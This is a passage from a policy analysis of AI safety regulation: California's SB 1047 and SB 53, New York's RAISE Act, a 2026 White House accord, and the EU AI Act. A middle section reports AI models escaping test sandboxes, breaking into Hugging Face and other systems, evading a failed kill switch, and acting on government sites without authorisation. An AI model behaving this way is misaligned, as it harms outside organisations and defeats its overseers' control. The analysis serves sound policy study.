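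They also point out that five of the 17 authors of an article calling for evidence-based AI policy had company ties that the article did not disclose. One of the five was Li, a co-founder of the AI company World Labs. The article's lead author, Rishi Bommasani, later helped write the California report. Such ties are a good reason to check the article's reasoning, but they don't show that it is wrong. The two sides are also closer on policy than their rhetoric suggests. Li's group went on to recommend much of what Casper and colleagues want, including mandatory disclosure and incident reporting, and it stressed the value of independent evaluation.

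The law professor Matthew Tokson argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) that governments may restrict a technology even if nobody can quantify the danger. He was replying to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are meaningless because there are no past cases to check them against. Tokson recommends a worst-case rule, formally called "maximin". He adds that forecasters can break extinction into steps (very capable AI, failure to align it with human goals, and humans losing control of the planet to it) and estimate the probability of each from related history, such as the damage that invasive species do to native ones.

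Breaking the risk into steps makes estimates possible but not precise. If each of three steps could have a probability anywhere from 10 to 90 percent, their product could be anywhere from 0.1 to 73 percent. Tokson also relies on a survey in which, he writes, a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 percent or higher. In the best-known survey, of 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the share giving at least 10 percent ranged from 38 to 51 percent depending on how the question was worded, and only one wording produced a majority.

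Maximin is also open to Sunstein's objection that restriction has a worst case too. Tokson limits the rule to "nontrivial" risks, so officials still need a rough estimate of the probability. He also concedes that regulation could be unjustified if its uncertain costs outweigh its uncertain benefits. This leaves the modest claim that a lack of precise numbers does not by itself rule out regulation. That claim weakens the case of the most extreme opponents of SB 1047, but it does not show that a $100 million threshold, a shutdown duty and an annual audit would make a catastrophe much less likely.

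### Who supported and opposed the bills

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which works on catastrophic risk, sponsored SB 1047 with the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality. More than 100 actors, directors and other entertainment figures urged Newsom to sign the bill, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which had recently been on strike partly over AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, also supported it. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

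OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, who owned the rival developer xAI, supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, and after legislators made some of them, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Anthropic was weighing costs against benefits, though it offered no figures. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up funder Y Combinator campaigned against the bill, arguing that legal risk would hurt start-ups and developers who publish their models for others to modify.

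Some of the most influential opposition came from Newsom's own party. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley, and several California colleagues wrote to him that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models and that the bill could harm American competitiveness. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed it. Party affiliation does not explain the veto, since Democrats had also written and passed the bill.

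The coalition for SB 53 was broader in some ways. The Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety's group as a sponsor, and the other two sponsors stayed. The state's labour federation, the service workers' union SEIU, children's advocates and the University of California all supported the bill. So did Anthropic, this time without reservation about the overall approach. In its letter to legislators, the company wrote that it already followed practices like those in the bill and that a law would stop competitors from cutting back on safety disclosures to gain an advantage. This is close to the pattern Jonathan Wiener and Rogers described, in which a company supports a rule that costs its rivals more than itself.

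The business groups that still objected mostly argued over details. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wanted 60 days to correct violations before any fine, and complained that a company might pay $1 million for a paperwork error. They also objected that the bill left out small developers with dangerous models. Taken at face value, this is an argument for a wider law, but a wider law would also have given start-ups a reason to join the opposition.

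James Q. Wilson expected bills like these to fail without an advocate or a scandal. SB 1047 failed despite a determined advocate. SB 53 passed without a scandal because legislators had reduced its cost to companies until one of the largest was willing to support it.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill required safety plans and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Like SB 1047, it also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

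Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The new version lowered the fines to $1 million and $3 million, dropped the release ban, and applied the main duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline, which is much shorter than California's, and created an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same pattern across American states, where the strictest bills have failed and modest ones that match what companies already do have become law.

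The legislatures of California and New York both passed a ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks, and the governors stopped it. A governor answers for the whole state's economy and is the last person companies need to persuade. Newsom's first substantive point in his veto message was that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. New York's AI industry is much smaller, so the fear of losing local companies can only partly explain the governors' decisions.

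### The first year of SB 53

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks so that later laws can be better, in *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November assessment of the law. They report that dangers that were hypothetical when the law passed have since become documented concerns, because models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They call for stronger independent evaluation, fuller reporting of serious incidents, and preparation for AI that fully automates AI research, but still regard the law as a critical first step. They are not neutral judges of it, since Singer, the lead writer, and Cuéllar both worked on the 2025 expert report that first set out the "trust but verify" approach.

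SB 53 has fallen short most clearly on incident reporting. It counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures somebody. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reported that a hack involving OpenAI fell outside the law, and that Senator Wiener thought the narrower law was a mistake.

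An earlier draft of SB 53 defined incidents more broadly. Legislators narrowed several categories to events that cause harm, in the same late round of amendments that removed audits. SB 1047 would have required a report whenever a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. That bill might have covered the hack, depending on how officials judged the risk. Casper and colleagues had warned about this kind of gap, in which a government asks for evidence and then writes a law that doesn't require anyone to collect it.

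The public has limited information about the reports the state received, because the Office of Emergency Services will not publish its first anonymised summary of incidents until 2027. Companies have published frameworks and risk assessments, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, and has to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough."

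The hacks changed Newsom's position. On September 18, 2026, in the same month as the White House accord on loss of control, he signed an executive order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. According to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, he gave state agencies until mid-November to develop recommendations on four measures:

- mandatory independent verification of developers' safety claims
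- auditors who work inside the companies
- "kill switches" for shutting models down
- wider reporting of incidents

On November 18, Governor Newsom's office announced next steps towards mandatory standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

He cannot impose most of this without the legislature. Two other new laws prepare for audits without requiring them. SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme of state-approved auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors starting in 2029. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls of mandatory audits. Any binding standard would also face the federal effort to override state AI laws.

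SB 53 became law before any notable accident, so alarm events had little to do with its passage. But the hacks were a major reason that kill switches and audits were reconsidered. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required both measures and asked for evidence, and the hacks two years later provided the kind he had asked for.

### The four coding questions

| Question | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
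| --- | --- | --- |
| How early? | Early. No model had caused a catastrophe, and the evidence was laboratory tests and expert opinion | Early, with more laboratory evidence but still no catastrophe |
| How stringent? | Duty of care, with a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Disclosure, with fines for companies that break their own published plans |
| Who bears the burden of proof? | Shared. Developers had to test their models and certify compliance, but the attorney general would have had to prove a violation in court | The government, which must show that a company misreported or broke its own plan |
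| Was there a benefit test? | No. Newsom weighed safety against innovation in his veto message but estimated neither | No |

SB 53 is precautionary, but it is among the mildest forms of precaution. SB 1047 would have been considerably stricter, though still not strongly precautionary, because developers could have released a model without first proving its safety to an official. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 was closer in spirit to cost-benefit balancing, since he weighed the risk of catastrophe against the harm to innovation, but he did so without numbers and no procedure required him to.

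## The White House accord on loss of control

The hacks that moved Newsom towards kill switches and audits also prompted a response from Washington. On September 29, 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on controlling the most powerful AI models. The accord is an unenforceable promise, even though some researchers think loss of control could end in human extinction, the largest stated stakes of any AI risk.

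### Two escapes and two pauses

Developers test a model's hacking skills in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the model out of other people's systems. In 2026, several models escaped from their sandboxes.

The best-known escape became public in July. OpenAI was putting two models through cybersecurity tests, including ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws on its own. While trying to complete the tests, the models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. One of the two was GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI concluded that the main driver was an unreleased research model, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI also found evidence that its training may have accidentally reinforced the behaviour. In one training run, agents increasingly learned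 to probe and exploit parts of their environment. This behaviour would be harder to fix than a hole in a sandbox, which an engineer can close, because a habit that training rewards is likely to return in the next model.

After the July break-in, OpenAI halted development for a time and tightened its security. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reported that these upgrades were not enough. On September 20 another internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in the filter on DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch also failed. Within a week the company paused training again. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again.

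The second pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes two of the cases. At the Department of Education, agents found developer keys for government data, though they gathered only public information. In the other, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked to.

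Other companies had incidents like OpenAI's. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed a similar escape, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

These are small examples of loss of control. OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face break-in to models trying to pass a test, which is far from trying to seize power. But the incidents support two claims that had rested largely on argument and laboratory work. A model may cross its developer's boundaries to finish a task, and a developer that knows about the problem may fail to contain the next model.

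Most of the evidence comes from the companies, which choose what to disclose. The New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI had dismissed employees' security concerns months before the break-in. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the newspaper had seen emails in which executives pressed for faster testing.

### Four layers of controls

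The accord's formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text. Each company undertakes to set up four layers of controls:

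1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing.
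4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards and accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalty, and Duball notes that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Asked about oversight, Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch bad actors.

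The accord has gaps even if every company keeps its word. The auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do, so a developer with weak controls that work as designed would pass. SB 53 has the same gap, but California can at least fine a company for breaking its own plan. The reports go to the company's board, and none of the four layers sends anything to the government or the public. No layer requires a company to stop training when its controls fail, as OpenAI has twice done voluntarily.

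In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, had already made a similar promise to the Biden administration, to test models internally and externally before release. The 2026 accord adds the involvement of directors. It has also included some dates since early December, when the administration's task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, agreed a timetable with the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments.

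| Deadline | What each company has promised |
| --- | --- |
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check that the company is keeping its promises |

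The dates make it easier for journalists to notice a broken promise, but none of them is a deadline for the auditors to finish. A company may hire its auditor a month before it has any standards to audit.

### The bill that one senator stopped

Also on September 29, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the Democratic vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. The bill would have made AI safety reviews mandatory, whereas the accord left them to the companies. Warner asked for unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to Warner's office. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, reported that Warner would keep trying but expected Congress to be away until after the November 3 elections.

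One objection is little evidence of how many senators would have voted for the bill. But slower routes were blocked too. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported the same day that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the election.

Two weeks earlier those negotiators had seemed to want something much stronger than the accord. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their draft would have put a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. It would also have overridden state AI laws, which many advocates of regulation would not accept. In a letter of September 16 published by ARI (2026), the lobby group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined consumer organisations, groups concerned with catastrophic risk and the conservative Institute for Family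 Studies in asking senators for binding standards and mandatory independent audits, and insisted with them that states keep the right to go further.

Among other senators, the Republican John Kennedy proposed a kill switch, the independent Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and the Republican Josh Hawley had a safety bill. None of these had a date for a vote, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Senators on the left and the right wanted strict rules, but their support was split among several bills, and Trump opposed regulation in general, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

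*The Great American AI Act* (2026), a House discussion draft from the office of Republican Representative Jay Obernolte, defines acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk partly by the "anticipated benefits" of a frontier model. The draft would have applied a form of cost-benefit balancing to catastrophic risk, more openly than any other proposal in this dispute.

### Employees and a chief executive ask for a slower pace

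Some of the strongest pressure for rules came from inside the companies. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 of their employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. The signatories wanted these tools to exist before anyone had to decide whether to use them.

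Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk backed the call. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined what a law should contain. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing, and let evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

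If a company finished such a model on March 1, it could not use the model to help build its successor until some time between April 30 and May 30. The wait applies at the point where people are most likely to lose control, since a model with a hidden flaw could pass it on while humans review less and less of the work. As with the 90-day delay in the worked example, the wait's value would depend on whether anyone used the time to look for the flaw.

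Amodei opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. He also says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. His proposals are in some respects stricter than SB 1047, a bill Anthropic had hesitated over two years earlier.

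### Regulatory capture and China

David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain, often by burdening smaller competitors, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The criticism is somewhat convincing for mandatory audits and risk assessments, since a company with Anthropic's revenue can pay for them far more easily than a start-up can. It is less convincing for the waiting period, which would restrict whichever company had the strongest model and would probably help its rivals catch up. More than 1,100 employees also have weaker reasons than their employers to want a legal barrier against competitors, although many presumably own shares.

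The argument about competition with China is more serious. The administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 said that the United States was in a race for "global dominance", and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes the resulting policy as hands-off. Three days before the accord, the Associated Press quoted Trump as saying that the country would not be "putting on brakes" because "we're leading China by a lot".

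The effect of a delay depends on how far behind Chinese developers are. Some estimates cited during the cryptography dispute put them about 90 days behind. With that lead, a 60-day wait that stopped all research would use up two-thirds of it, and a second would eliminate it. The actual loss would be smaller, because the wait would only stop a company from using its best model for research, while its staff and older models carried on. If the lead is nearer a year, even a complete 60-day stop would use up only about a sixth of it. Trump's claim that the lead is large therefore weakens his case against a short delay.

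Warner argues that the United States can strengthen AI safety without losing the race (PBS News, *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety*, 2026). Amodei proposes combining a slower pace with continued chip controls and an agreement with Beijing. In the week before the accord, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI dangers, and Amodei notes that the White House has since taken steps towards an incident hotline, but neither country has promised to slow down.

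Others thought self-regulation was right for now. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" but said it left questions open. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters it was "a start".

### What a British committee asked for

In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took nearly the opposite view in *Guardrails for growth: AI safety and security*, published in November 2026. It asked for a statutory right of access to models, evidence of safety before release, and a power to stop. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests leading models, but only with the developers' agreement, and under the committee's approach developers could no longer refuse.

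| Proposal | Who checks the models | Could the government stop a model? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House accord | The company, and an auditor that it hires | No |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Not settled | Yes |
| Amodei's outline | Outside testers, and evaluators inside the company | Yes, including training |
| Commons committee | The state, with a legal right of access | Yes |

The demand for evidence before release matters most for the burden of proof. If officials could block a model because the evidence was poor, Britain would have something close to prior approval, and developers would have to make the case that their models were safe.

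A select committee can only make recommendations. Ministers normally have two months to reply, so a formal answer would be due in January 2027. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the companies that develop the most powerful models, so the committee is partly asking the government to keep that commitment. Britain also has less to lose than the United States from strict rules, because most of the companies affected are American. Those companies could, however, respond by releasing models in Britain late or not at all.

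### Why the largest stakes drew a promise

A shortage of alarm events cannot explain the accord's weakness. Within three months, the public had heard of break-ins, escapes and a failed kill switch, and the accord's wording on unintended hacking is clearly a response to them. As with Mythos and the June order, the incidents seem to have determined the timing and subject but to have had little effect on strictness. They may also have been too mild to prompt more. Hugging Face was a victim, but no one was hurt, and the agencies involved reported no damage.

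Loss of control also fits badly with security framing. In chip exports, China was both the customer and the adversary, so restrictions hurt it. When a model escapes from an American laboratory, there is no foreign enemy to restrict, and China becomes an argument for continuing development. Trump's answer about enforcement shows the difficulty, because he spoke of catching people who use AI for bad ends, and nobody at OpenAI had meant to attack Hugging Face.

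The law also mattered, because Congress had given the Commerce Department the power to refuse export licences years before the chip rule, but no comparable statute lets a federal agency halt the training or release of a model. A binding rule would have required either a new statute or an untested reading of an older power. Trump did not ask for a statute. He believed that fears about AI were overblown, according to Condon, and he opposed federal legislation. His preference is the simplest explanation for the form the accord took, and he could defend it by citing the race with China.

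James Q. Wilson's scheme works less well here than it did for SB 1047, because several of the companies that would have borne the cost of a binding rule were asking for one. Their support should have made a law easier to pass, but the companies signed the voluntary version when Trump offered it, and the advocates could not agree on whether to accept a federal law that overrode state ones.

One argument for a voluntary response is that methods for evaluating frontier models are immature, so a binding standard written in September 2026 might have required the wrong tests. This is a fair argument for the flexible approach that Winter and Bullock recommend, but their approach depends on the government learning what developers know, and the accord leaves that knowledge with company boards. Officials may learn some of it through the NSA's voluntary testing under the June order, though mostly about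 cyber capability. As in California, the case for mandatory incident reports and audits is that officials would have learned more at little cost.

Some of the pressure has moved to the courts. Duball reports a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, in which the plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. If they won, developers would have a financial reason to contain their models. But courts compensate for harm that has already happened, and after the most extreme loss of control there would be no one to sue.

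### The four coding questions

| Question | White House accord, September 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| How early? | Late for unauthorised access, which developers had already documented. Early for catastrophe, which had not occurred |
| How stringent? | Voluntary promise, with dates but no penalty |
| Who bears the burden of proof? | Neither side. Each company assesses its own controls and chooses its auditor |
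| Was there a benefit test? | No. The accord is not a regulation, and nobody published a comparison of costs and benefits |

The accord belongs in the third category, government inaction and voluntary promises. It would become precautionary if Congress made the four layers compulsory, but the rule would still be mild unless Congress also set a standard for the auditors to apply.

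## What the EU AI Act bans, balances and delays

The European Union already has some of the binding powers that the British committee asked for and the White House accord left out. Its AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and takes effect in stages. The Act bans a short list of practices, allows a longer list of "high-risk" uses if they meet certain conditions, and sets separate duties for companies that build general-purpose models. Most other AI systems face light disclosure rules or none.

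The same lawmakers wrote all of these rules in one negotiation, so a European preference for precaution cannot explain why they treated some risks more strictly than others.

### The banned practices

The European Commission proposed four bans in April 2021. Article 5 of the final Act contained eight:

- manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques, where significant harm is likely
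- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty, where significant harm is likely
- scoring people on their social behaviour, if this leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
- building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras
- inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons
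- sorting people by their biometric data to infer their race, politics, religion or sexual orientation
- live facial recognition, or similar remote identification, by police in public places, with exceptions

These bans have applied since February 2, 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that the banned practices "inherently violate fundamental rights and Union values". This argument differs from precaution because, if a practice is wrong in itself, officials have no uncertainty about harm to resolve and little reason to compare its benefits with its costs.

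But officials did consider the downsides of banning too much. When they presented the proposal to member states in 2021, they described the bans as "deliberately narrow to remain proportionate and not hinder innovation", according to slides in a working paper of the Council of the EU. The final wording is narrow too. For example, it bans manipulative systems only when significant harm is at least reasonably likely. A legal study, *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025), separates the absolute bans from the relative ones, which allow exceptions, and finds that the bans restrict little. A year after they took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement action, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

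### How police kept some live facial recognition

The ban on live facial recognition was the hardest to agree on. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) sets out the three negotiating texts side by side. National governments, which run police forces, wanted wider exceptions than the Commission had proposed, and the European Parliament wanted none.

| Text | When police could use live facial recognition in public |
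| --- | --- |
| Commission, April 2021 | To find victims of crime or missing children, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in 32 kinds of crime with maximum sentences of at least three years |
| Member states, December 2022 | Much the same, plus threats to critical infrastructure and any other crime with a maximum sentence of at least five years |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Never |
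| Final Act, 2024 | To find missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, or to find suspects in 16 kinds of crime with maximum sentences of at least four years |

Negotiators settled the matter in December 2023 after about three days of talks. Parliament gave up its complete ban. In return, it got a shorter list of crimes than the Commission had proposed and kept versions of several bans the Commission had left out, including those on emotion recognition and on collecting facial images. Both sides cited worst cases, with members of Parliament fearing that cameras would track everyone in a city and governments speaking of abducted children and terrorists.

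A police force that wants to use an exception needs a national law that permits it and, except in emergencies, advance authorisation from a judge or an independent authority. It must also weigh the harm of not using the system against the effect on people's rights. For the police, the ban therefore works as a system of prior approval with a small balancing exercise in each case.

The ban is also limited to "real-time" identification, which the Act defines as identification without a significant delay. The definition includes short delays, so that police cannot evade the rule by waiting a little, but it does not give a number of minutes. Searching recorded video after a longer delay is a high-risk use, which the Act permits with safeguards.

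### The exclusion for national security

Article 2 of the Act excludes AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (quoted from a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An intelligence agency scanning a crowd for national security therefore needs only what its own country's law requires, while a police force using the same cameras to find a robbery suspect needs a judge's permission.

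Security framing produced earlier and stricter rules in the American chip controls, but in the EU AI Act it led to a full exemption. This is partly because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and governments insisted on keeping that power. The two cases also differ in who would use the technology, since American officials were restricting AI that might strengthen an adversary and European officials were exempting AI they might want to use themselves.

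### What a high-risk system must do

The high-risk category covers AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices and lifts, and AI used in eight sensitive areas, including hiring, education, credit, policing and border control. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, as a cost-benefit analyst would.

A company that wants to sell a program for sorting job applications has to look for risks and reduce them, check its training data for bias, make the program keep logs, and design it so that a person can oversee and overrule it. The company must then assess whether the program meets these requirements, sign a declaration and register the program in an EU database. In most of the sensitive areas the company does this assessment itself, but outside bodies check some biometric systems and some products.

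The developer bears the burden of proof, but only has to show in its technical documents that the system meets the Act's requirements. It may sell a system that still carries some risk if it judges that risk acceptable. It can also decide that a system in a sensitive area poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk, as long as it documents its reasoning and registers the system.

The Commission can add uses to the list of high-risk uses if they fall within the eight areas and are at least as risky as those already there. The criteria in *Article 7 Amendments to Annex III* include how many people could be harmed, whether they could avoid the system and whether the damage could be undone. The Commission must also consider the "magnitude and likelihood of benefit" of using the system, but it need not find that the benefits of regulating exceed the costs. To remove a use, it must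 find that the use no longer poses a significant risk, so high compliance costs alone are not enough.

### The Commission's cost estimates

The Commission published an impact assessment with its 2021 proposal. It compared several options, from voluntary labels to mandatory rules for all AI, and chose mandatory rules for high-risk systems with voluntary codes for the rest. It estimated these costs for a typical high-risk system priced at about €170,000:

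| Cost | Who pays | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meeting the requirements | Developer | €6,000 to €7,000 |
| Verifying compliance | Developer | €3,000 to €7,500 |
| Human oversight | User | €5,000 to €8,000 a year |

The developer's costs are 5 to 9 percent of the system's price. A user that kept the system for five years would spend €25,000 to €40,000 on oversight, several times what the developer pays. Some companies would also need a new quality management system, which a supporting study estimated would cost €193,000 to €330,000. That would be a heavy burden for a start-up with one product.

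The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, used the larger figures to calculate that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. CEPS, the research institute that led the supporting study, objected that the calculation treated all AI as high-risk, although the Commission expected only 5 to 15 percent of systems to fall into that category.

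The Commission listed the Act's main benefits, fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights, as impossible to quantify. It estimated the costs in euros and judged that the benefits justified them. This fits the broad view of costs and benefits in the Commission's 2000 communication on precaution.

The European Commission's internal Regulatory Scrutiny Board gave the first version of the impact assessment a negative opinion in December 2020 and approved a rewritten version in March 2021. The board judges the quality of the analysis, so it could send back poor work, but it did not require the benefits to exceed the costs.

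### General-purpose models

The 2021 proposal had no rules aimed at general-purpose models. Legislators added them after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the impact assessment did not cover them. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules and proposed voluntary codes of conduct, partly to protect European developers such as the French company Mistral. Negotiators compromised on modest duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for those with "systemic risk".

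Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations is presumed to have the high-impact capabilities that put it in the second group. California's threshold is ten times higher, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 calculations would be covered in Europe but exempt in California. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold and change the threshold as technology improves.

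The presumption puts the burden of proof on the developer. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a developer may contest the presumption by showing, from the model's capabilities, that the model poses no systemic risk. Until the developer succeeds, the heavier duties apply, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous.

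All developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Developers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, test their models with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists systemic risks such as loss of control and easier development of chemical or biological weapons. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained full enforcement powers a year later, including the power to order a model off the market.

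The EU therefore has a statute covering the danger that the White House left to a voluntary accord. But the statute excludes research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, and an unreleased model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. It is unclear how far the Commission could act in such a case.

### Does the Code of Practice invoke precaution?

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign has to comply in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

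In that chapter, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories recognise "the important role of the Precautionary Principle", particularly for systemic risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess. The Act itself does not use the phrase. The principle has only one direct consequence in the Code, which is that developers should take account of likely growth in a model's use and abilities when they identify risks.

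The operative parts of the chapter are more precautionary than that clause:

1. A developer sets measurable levels of dangerous capability and says in advance which risks it will accept.
2. It tests the model against those levels and adds a safety margin, in case the tests missed something or the safeguards fail.
3. It continues developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.
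4. Before the model goes on sale, it sends the AI Office a report justifying that judgement.

The American Clean Air Act also requires a safety margin, but the EPA sets the limits under that law, while developers set their own under the Code. The AI Office can challenge a developer's reasoning, which California cannot do under SB 53, but the developer does not have to wait for approval before releasing the model.

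The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face these duties. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update the threshold. Otherwise, a rule meant for the most advanced models would start to burden much less advanced ones.

### The retreat on high-risk rules

Those who wanted to loosen the Act argued that it would make Europe poorer. In a 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, counted the EU's digital rules among the burdens on European technology companies. In July 2025 more than 40 European executives, from companies including Airbus, Mistral and the chip-equipment maker ASML, signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause on both the high-risk rules and those for general-purpose models. The Commission rejected the request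 within a day, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule that August.

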